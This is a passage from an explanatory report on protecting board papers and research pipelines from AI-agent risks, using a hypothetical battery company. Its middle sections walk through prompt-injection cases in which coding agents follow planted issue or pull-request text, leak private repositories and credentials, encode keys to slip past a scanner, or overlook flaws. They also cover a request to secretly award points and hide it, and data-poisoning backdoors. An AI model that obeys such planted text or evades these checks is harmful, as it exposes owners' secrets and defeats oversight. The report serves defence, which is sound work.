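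Diligent's research institute co-sponsored the survey of US public-company directors described earlier. According to Corporate Board Member, the survey's 49% figure for consumer tools is the share of directors who had heard of board members using them, so it is weaker evidence of how many directors use them themselves. In the same survey, 96% knew of no case of board materials being entered into an unapproved tool. This may be because directors use consumer tools only for public research, but directors also rarely see what their colleagues upload.

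Deloitte and the Society for Corporate Governance surveyed company secretaries, lawyers and other governance staff for *Board use of AI* (2026). At public companies, 71% were unsure whether their directors had used AI for meeting-related work. A third had no specific measures against unapproved tools, and only 6% monitored company-issued devices or accounts.

The Norwegian School of Economics, which doesn't sell board software, found a similar pattern in its survey *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom*. Three quarters of the board members surveyed used AI in some form. Of those, 82% used publicly available services, and many relied on free or individually paid accounts. The school recruited respondents partly through board associations and LinkedIn, so people interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer.

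Some companies have brought this use in-house. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that Lloyds Banking Group acknowledged in April that its executives and directors use an AI agent to plan agendas and analyse material before meetings.

### A portal, a company assistant or a private account

Most directors work outside the company's offices and network, often on their own devices, and many serve on several boards. They generally have three ways to use AI on a board paper.

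| | Board portal's built-in AI | General company assistant | Director's private account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data it can reach | Board papers the director may open | Often email and shared files as well | Whatever the director uploads, perhaps from several companies |
| Exposure to outsiders' text | Low, unless the portal adds news or web search | High if it searches incoming email | High if it browses the web |
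| Company's control | Permissions, logs and deletion, if the vendor provides them | Usually the best logs and settings | Almost none |
| Main drawback | One vendor holds the whole archive | Outside directors may have no account | The company may never learn of a leak |

A personal chatbot account that remembers earlier chats could mix the secrets of different boards. Suppose a Tarnbrook director also serves on the board of a carmaker that buys batteries. The director uploads the acquisition paper to the chatbot, then a month later asks it for a note on the carmaker's suppliers. If the chatbot remembers the acquisition, it could include it in the note. Goodwin lists other ways a consumer tool may expose board papers, including training on the papers, access by the vendor's staff and a breach of the vendor's systems.

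A portal avoids much of this if it works as the vendor describes. OnBoard claims in *How Your Board's Data Stays Protected When AI Is in the Room* that its AI sends text to Microsoft's cloud over a private connection, that Microsoft neither keeps the text nor trains on it, and that a summary has the same access permissions as its source. It also claims to log every request. Outside auditors check its general security controls, but OnBoard offers no test of whether text planted in a board paper could mislead the model.

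Extra features can weaken a board portal's security. According to Diligent's *Meet your AI Board Member*, the company's new agent reads past board packs and committee minutes, and monitors news and company earnings between meetings. Diligent claims that directors' data never reaches a consumer model. But the agent can access both confidential material and text written by outsiders, so a buyer should ask whether one session can contain both and whether that session can send anything out.

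A portal with no web search, email or other outside connection is probably the best of the three choices for reading board papers. A company assistant can be just as safe if its administrators restrict it in the same way, and it would avoid giving another vendor a copy of the archive.

### Tarnbrook's June meeting

Tarnbrook has nine directors. One also sits on the board of the competitor's largest customer, so she takes no part in the acquisition. The company could handle the June meeting as follows:

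1. **Separate stores.** The company secretary creates one document store for the full board, one for each committee and one for the acquisition, each with its own index and readers. A drafting session normally opens only one store.
2. **Drafting without outside connections.** The session that drafts the acquisition paper can't use the open web, read incoming mail or send anything outside the company. Staff collect any public reports beforehand and put them in a folder.
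3. **Summaries with the same readers as their sources.** The portal releases the papers a week before the meeting. All nine directors get a summary of the ordinary papers, and only eight get a summary of the acquisition paper.
4. **A session without AI.** The meeting software transcribes the routine items. Before the directors discuss the acquisition, the company secretary stops the transcription and removes any notetakers, and the director with the conflict leaves. The finance director announces the maximum bid, which isn't in the board book, and the lawyers give their advice. The company secretary takes notes by hand.
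5. **Access that ends.** The directors and the board agent lose access to the papers the day after the meeting. A separate, shorter permission lets the agent draft minutes from the routine transcript. Tarnbrook deletes the recording and transcript 14 days after the board approves the minutes, unless a lawsuit is likely.

The Star (2026) notes that some video-call apps let users turn on transcription by default, so someone has to stop it deliberately. A guest's own notetaker can also join the call.

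The time limit matters most for old papers. If Tarnbrook keeps its board books for seven years, the limit means the agent can open each one for eight days instead of 2,555. The archive still needs protection from a direct break-in.

| Choice | What it costs |
|---|---|
| Separate stores | More work for the company secretary, and an agent that may miss a conflict between an ordinary loan contract and the acquisition |
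| Inherited readers | Several summaries instead of one, and delays when someone has to approve wider sharing |
| No open web or incoming mail | Manual collection of public reports, and gaps when a new question arises |
| Access that ends after the meeting | Directors have to ask the company secretary for old papers |
| Sessions without AI | Slower minutes, no instant analysis and less time for directors to study the maximum bid |

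The last drawback is the hardest to accept, because directors might benefit most from having AI challenge their assumptions when they are deciding on a takeover. They can still use AI this way in the portal before the meeting, with a copy of the acquisition paper that omits the bid. Tarnbrook could also allow a restricted agent in the session if it decided that better analysis was worth the extra risk.

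### Whether strict rules drive directors to private tools

A director who has 400 pages to read by tomorrow may ignore all these rules and upload the board book to a chatbot. This is a serious objection to a simple ban, because a ban leaves the director with just as much to read.

The evidence suggests that directors can accept rules when they have an approved way to use AI. In the OnBoard survey, 50% of directors whose boards had no policy used AI to summarise board books, compared with 80% of those whose boards enforced one. Only 32 respondents came from boards with an enforced policy, and OnBoard acknowledges that such boards are more likely to belong to large companies with more resources. The comparison also doesn't show which tools those directors used. In the Norwegian survey, 93% of those with guidelines said they followed them, although people tend to overstate their own compliance.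 Respondents wanted secure, approved tools and clear guidelines more than training.

In a 2026 ruling in an Australian case against directors of the casino company Star Entertainment, the judge accepted that directors use AI to get through board papers. But he objected to the "quiet normalisation of private reliance" on computer summaries without an agreed policy, according to Neely (2026) in *AI in the boardroom*. The directors had argued that nobody could expect them to read hundreds of pages before each meeting, especially when some papers arrived only minutes beforehand. The judge criticised this argument, according to Clayton Utz's *The role of AI in corporate governance*, which stresses that directors must still exercise their own judgement.

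Tarnbrook can make its rules easier to follow by sending shorter papers a week early, providing a summary in the portal, and having someone available to help directors who can't log in. It can also block downloads and put each reader's name on every page. A determined director could still photograph the screen and give the picture to a chatbot, so the maximum bid is safer if it never appears on screen.

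## Protecting research and development pipelines

Tarnbrook can keep the maximum bid off every screen, but its research agent has to read the coating's recipe to improve it. The agent also needs far more outside material than the board agent does, including published papers, data from universities and suppliers, and software packages (ready-made code that other programs use). It also runs code, so an attacker who misleads it may gain control of a computer.

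Software teams use automated workflows to build and test each change to their code, and many of these workflows now include an AI agent. Microsoft notes that the machine running a workflow on GitHub may receive cloud credentials, keys to other companies' services and tokens for publishing packages. An attacker who steals a publishing token can send malicious code to everyone who installs the company's software.

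Some attackers may want to corrupt the research instead of stealing it. Tarnbrook still has its recipe if a thief copies it, but altered test results could lead the company to abandon a good coating.

### A public bug report that opened private files

On GitHub, each project keeps its code and files in a repository. Anyone can open an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository, while private ones are closed to outsiders. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how an issue could expose private files through GitHub's connector for agents. The security company set up an account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private ones. The attack worked as follows:

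1. The attacker opens an issue in the public repository, with instructions for any agent that reads it.
2. The account's owner asks an agent running on Claude Opus 4 to look at the open issues.
3. The agent reads the issue, follows the instructions and opens the private repositories, which the owner's credential allows.
4. The agent copies what it found into a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, in the public repository. Anyone can read it there.

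The pull request revealed the name of a private project, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary. By default, the user had to approve each tool call, but Invariant Labs observes that many users choose "Always Allow". GitHub couldn't fix the problem by patching the connector, because it had worked as designed.

Invariant Labs suggests letting an agent use only one repository per session. The agent in the demonstration could then have read the hostile issue but not the private files. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules, but this rule is simple enough for a company to implement itself. The rule offers less protection when one repository contains both secrets and text from strangers.

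GitHub (2025) added a different safeguard that August. Its connector scans tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as credentials. The scan can catch a key with a recognisable format, but it would probably miss a salary or a coating recipe.

### Three coding agents that gave up their keys

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published Comment and Control, an attack he had developed with researchers from Johns Hopkins University. It worked on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub that run inside GitHub workflows. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's account.

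Anthropic's agent checks pull requests for security flaws. Guan's attack on it had four steps:

1. A stranger opens a pull request with instructions in its title.
2. The workflow starts automatically and copies the title into the agent's prompt.
3. The agent follows the instructions and lists the programs running on the machine, along with their settings. The settings include the project's Anthropic key and GitHub token.
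4. The agent reports the keys as a security finding, and the workflow posts the finding as a comment on the pull request.

Google's agent posted its own key in public after reading instructions in an issue's title and comments.

Guan hid his instructions to GitHub's Copilot agent in an HTML comment, which GitHub stores but doesn't display, so the person who assigned the issue to Copilot saw only a harmless request. The agent had three further protections, and Guan got past all of them. GitHub had removed the keys from the program that ran the agent's commands, but the agent could still read them in the program that had started that one. A scanner checked outgoing code for keys but missed these because the agent had encoded them. The firewall allowed connections to GitHub, so the agent could publish the encoded keys in a pull request.

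GitHub doesn't normally give a project's secrets to workflows triggered by outsiders' pull requests, but some projects change that setting. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic, Google, and GitHub confirmed the vulnerabilities. Anthropic blocked the command that listed the programs, and Google added warnings to the system prompt. GitHub classified the problem as a known architectural limitation. Guan objected that Anthropic's agent still had more tools than a security review needs.

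According to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*, researchers showed in August that a GitHub issue could make Claude Code run an attacker's code in Anthropic's own repository and expose its keys. They also examined Google's and OpenAI's coding agents and warned that companies using the vendors' default workflows could inherit the same weaknesses.

### Many exposed projects, few known attacks

The Johns Hopkins team also built an AI system that searches for such weaknesses, described in *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The system first works out how an outsider can start a project's agent, which of the outsider's words reach the model, and which tools the agent can actually use. It then writes an attack and revises it after each failure. Working on private copies with fake keys, it found 4,174 workflows it could hijack among 112,568 (3.7%). *Demystifying and Detecting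 Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) confirmed 496 exploitable cases in a separate set of 13,392 agent workflows. The paper also examined 1,033 AI components for such workflows and found that only 21 explicitly controlled who could call them.

Attackers seem to have used these openings rarely. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text aimed at AI and found 43 attacks, 19 of which tried to steal secrets. Nine named the target agent's real tools or output fields, so those attackers had studied the project's workflow. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them, but none after software removed the hidden comments.

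The search covered only hidden text in public places, so it would have missed the visible title that misled Anthropic's agent. At least one attack of this general kind seems to have caused real damage. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from Cline, a maker of coding agents, on an unauthorised release of its software in February 2026, and describes the case as prompt injection leading to credential theft.

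### Poisoned packages

Once Tarnbrook's research agent installs a poisoned package, the package's code can run with whatever access the machine has, whether or not it misleads the model.

In November 2026, attackers poisoned two releases of Microsoft's Agent Framework, the toolkit that includes the FIDES defence. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reports that the releases stole cloud and GitHub credentials whenever Python started. A company that installed either release to protect its agents could have had its credentials stolen.

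Stolen keys can lead to more poisoned packages. *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes attackers who used a leaked key that nobody had revoked to steal GitHub tokens, and who published a malicious release that stole credentials and installed a backdoor. State-backed groups also use poisoned packages. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon has linked North Korean hackers to a surge in such attacks.

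The Miasma worm of June 2026 partly targeted users of coding agents. In *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, Kurmi reports that attackers used a compromised account to add configuration files to a Microsoft repository. The files stole credentials when a developer opened the repository in Claude Code, Gemini CLI or certain other programming tools. GitHub then disabled 73 Microsoft repositories. Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026) says the worm had compromised all 73, but Kurmi describes a malicious change to only one, so the true number may be smaller.

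Tenable, a security company, found that packages in the Miasma campaign carried valid signed records of how they had been built. Such a record can show which system built a package, but not whether the code was clean before the build. Tenable traced the campaign to a developer's credential that had been in criminals' logs for seven weeks before anyone used it. A credential that expired after an hour would no longer have worked.

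### Corrupting results

Isbarov and colleagues showed how an outsider can make a code-review agent overlook a flaw. Coding agents look in a repository for a file of instructions from the project's owners, and an outsider can add such a file to a pull request. In the tested workflows, the agent loaded the outsider's file as if the owners had written it. One pull request contained security code with a subtle flaw, and its instruction file told the agent that another team checked code of that type. Claude reported the flaw when the file was absent but raised only unrelated points when it was present.

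Newer models generally did better. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both attacks that used instruction files, but both succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Isbarov and colleagues also tested defences against nine attacks and checked whether the agents could still complete five ordinary reviews.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary reviews completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
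| Not storing the GitHub token alongside the code | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Fewer tools for the agent | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Removing instruction files from the code under review | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| All three | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| All three, with reviews only for trusted contributors | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |

The numbers are small, but the first defence had no downside in these tests, so there is little reason to omit it. Restricting the agent's tools did not help against the attacks on its judgement, because the agent can overlook a flaw without using any tools.

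Simulated tests can miss such attacks. AgentDojo, the benchmark used for several results in earlier sections, predicted that 10 of the 14 attacks that worked in real workflows would fail, partly because its simulated machine lacked the credentials that a real one stores. Tarnbrook should therefore test its research agent in a copy of its own build system that stores fake credentials.

Nakibly and Babo found a real attempt at corruption in a small Discord game whose owner has a coding agent carry out players' requests. One player asked the agent to add a command that would also secretly give that player a million points, and to conceal the award during review.

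Attackers can also poison the data used to train a model. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. A trigger phrase then made the models produce gibberish. The effect was mild, but the number of documents needed hardly grew with model size.

None of these cases involved a misdirected drug or chip project, but small changes could plausibly do a lot of damage there.

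| Project | Small change | Possible result | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Swapped labels on two dose groups | The company drops the dose that works | Compare the labels with the instrument's original files |
| Chip | A looser timing limit in a test program | The chip passes simulation and fails after manufacture | Repeat the test with limits stored elsewhere |
| AI model | Test questions copied into the training data | The model seems better than it is | Use new questions that no agent has seen |

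Suppose Tarnbrook accepts a coating only if a battery cell keeps at least 90% of its capacity after 500 charges. Planted text makes the research agent change the software's temperature correction, which lowers every result by two percentage points. A cell that really keeps 91% now appears to keep 89%, so the laboratory drops its coating. The software still runs normally and no data leaves the company. The laboratory could catch the change by including an old coating in every batch. If that coating has always measured 85% and suddenly measures 83%, something is wrong with the test.

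### What trade-secret law expects

Tarnbrook relies on trade-secret law to protect its recipe, because a patent would publish it. Trade-secret law protects only owners who try to keep their secrets. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 requires "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, and the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of the same year requires "reasonable steps under the circumstances". Neither requires perfect security, so a company can sue a thief who gets past sensible precautions.

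If a rival stole the recipe by planting text for the agent to read and Tarnbrook sued, the rival's lawyers might argue that Tarnbrook never took reasonable measures to keep the recipe secret, because it gave the recipe to an agent that read strangers' text and could publish files. They could quote the Australian Signals Directorate's advice never to give agents broad access to sensitive data. The argument might fail while many careful companies do the same as Tarnbrook, but it will probably get stronger as such advice becomes standard. Tarnbrook could respond with access lists, logs and a contract that binds its AI provider to confidentiality.

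An agent that publishes the recipe on its own could do more legal damage than a thief. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court said that an owner who discloses a trade secret to people who have no duty to keep it confidential loses the right to it. Tarnbrook could argue that a brief accidental posting shouldn't count, but once competitors have read the recipe, a court may have little left to protect.

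Publishing an invention can also prevent the company from patenting it later. European patent law generally requires an invention to be unknown to the public when the company applies. It makes a narrow exception for abusive disclosures, but that probably wouldn't cover a mistake by the company's own agent. US law usually gives inventors a year to apply after their own disclosure.

### One task in a protected pipeline

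Suppose the head of research asks whether a newly published solvent would help Tarnbrook's coating dry faster. A safer pipeline could handle the request like this:

1. The research agent opens only the coating project's compartment, which has its own code, data, search index, memory and account. It can't open other projects or message the board agent.
2. A separate literature agent, which has no project files, searches for papers on this solvent and several others, so that its queries don't reveal Tarnbrook's choice. A reader without tools extracts the drying times, and the research agent receives only numbers and units.
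3. The research agent needs a new package for its simulation. It can install packages only from Tarnbrook's mirror, an internal store of versions that staff have reviewed. New releases usually wait two weeks, which gives other users time to discover a poisoned one, but urgent security fixes get a faster review. The harness ignores any instruction files that come with outside code.
4. The simulation runs on a throwaway machine with no internet connection and no lasting keys. A service elsewhere holds the key to the AI model, so neither the agent's commands nor a poisoned package can read it. The harness deletes the machine after the run.
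5. Laboratory instruments sign their raw data cryptographically, and a separate service signs each result together with the versions of the code and data behind it. A signature exposes later changes but doesn't show that the original was correct. A second machine therefore repeats important calculations from the raw data, using code that a scientist has reviewed.
6. A partner university wants the results. The head of research chooses the exact files and sends copies. The university's agent never enters the compartment.

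The compartments extend the rule of one repository per session to everything the agent uses, including its memory. A false drying time in a paper can still reach the simulation, so the laboratory has to check the value by experiment. The design also offers little protection against a chemist who already knows the recipe.

### The cost in research speed

These safeguards would slow Tarnbrook's research. The figures below are invented, but they show where the delays would arise.

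| Safeguard | Added delay |
|---|---|
| Throwaway machines | 3 minutes for each of 200 runs a week, or 10 hours of machine time |
| Reviewed packages | 2 working days for each of 6 new packages a month, or longer for recent releases |
| Separate literature agent | 20 minutes for each of 15 questions a week, or 5 hours |
| Human release to partners | Half a day for each of 2 releases a month |
| Project compartments | Missed connections between projects |

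The machine time matters least, because runs can happen in parallel. The missed connections between projects may matter most. A solvent that failed in one project might solve a problem in another, and an agent with access to both could notice this. Tarnbrook could have senior scientists look for such links and move selected results between compartments, but they would miss some links.

The expected loss gives a rough limit on how much delay is worthwhile. With the earlier invented figures, a 1% yearly chance of losing a $50 million recipe costs Tarnbrook $500,000 a year on average. Suppose the new coating will earn $10 million a year, and each week of delay costs a week's profit:

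longest worthwhile delay = $500,000 ÷ ($10 million ÷ 52) = 2.6 weeks a year

The calculation assumes that the safeguards remove the whole risk, which they won't. But Tarnbrook might accept a longer delay to avoid a loss that could ruin it. The calculation also leaves out corrupted results, which could waste months of work. For projects with less valuable secrets, throwaway machines and short-lived keys may be enough.

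### Model weights

An AI company also has to protect its models' weights. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards, and the developer can't take the copy back. Research agents often need to run a model, but they seldom need to read its weights file. The company can keep that file in a separate compartment that accepts jobs from agents and returns only answers or test scores. Two people should have to approve any export of the weights. This arrangement most slows researchers who study a model's internal activity, because they need closer access.

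The size of the weights helps the defender:

days needed to copy the weights = size of the file ÷ daily limit on outgoing data

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. If the compartment holding the weights can send out only 10 gigabytes a day, copying them takes 100 days, which gives the company time to notice. Compression could shorten this. An attacker could also train an imitation on the model's answers without access to the weights, so the company should limit and monitor the answers as well.

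A limit on the volume of outgoing data does not protect small secrets, such as a new training method that may fit on a few pages and could help a rival build a comparable model. Internal messages like those that Cathedral's agents reportedly gained access to at Anthropic could contain such a method.
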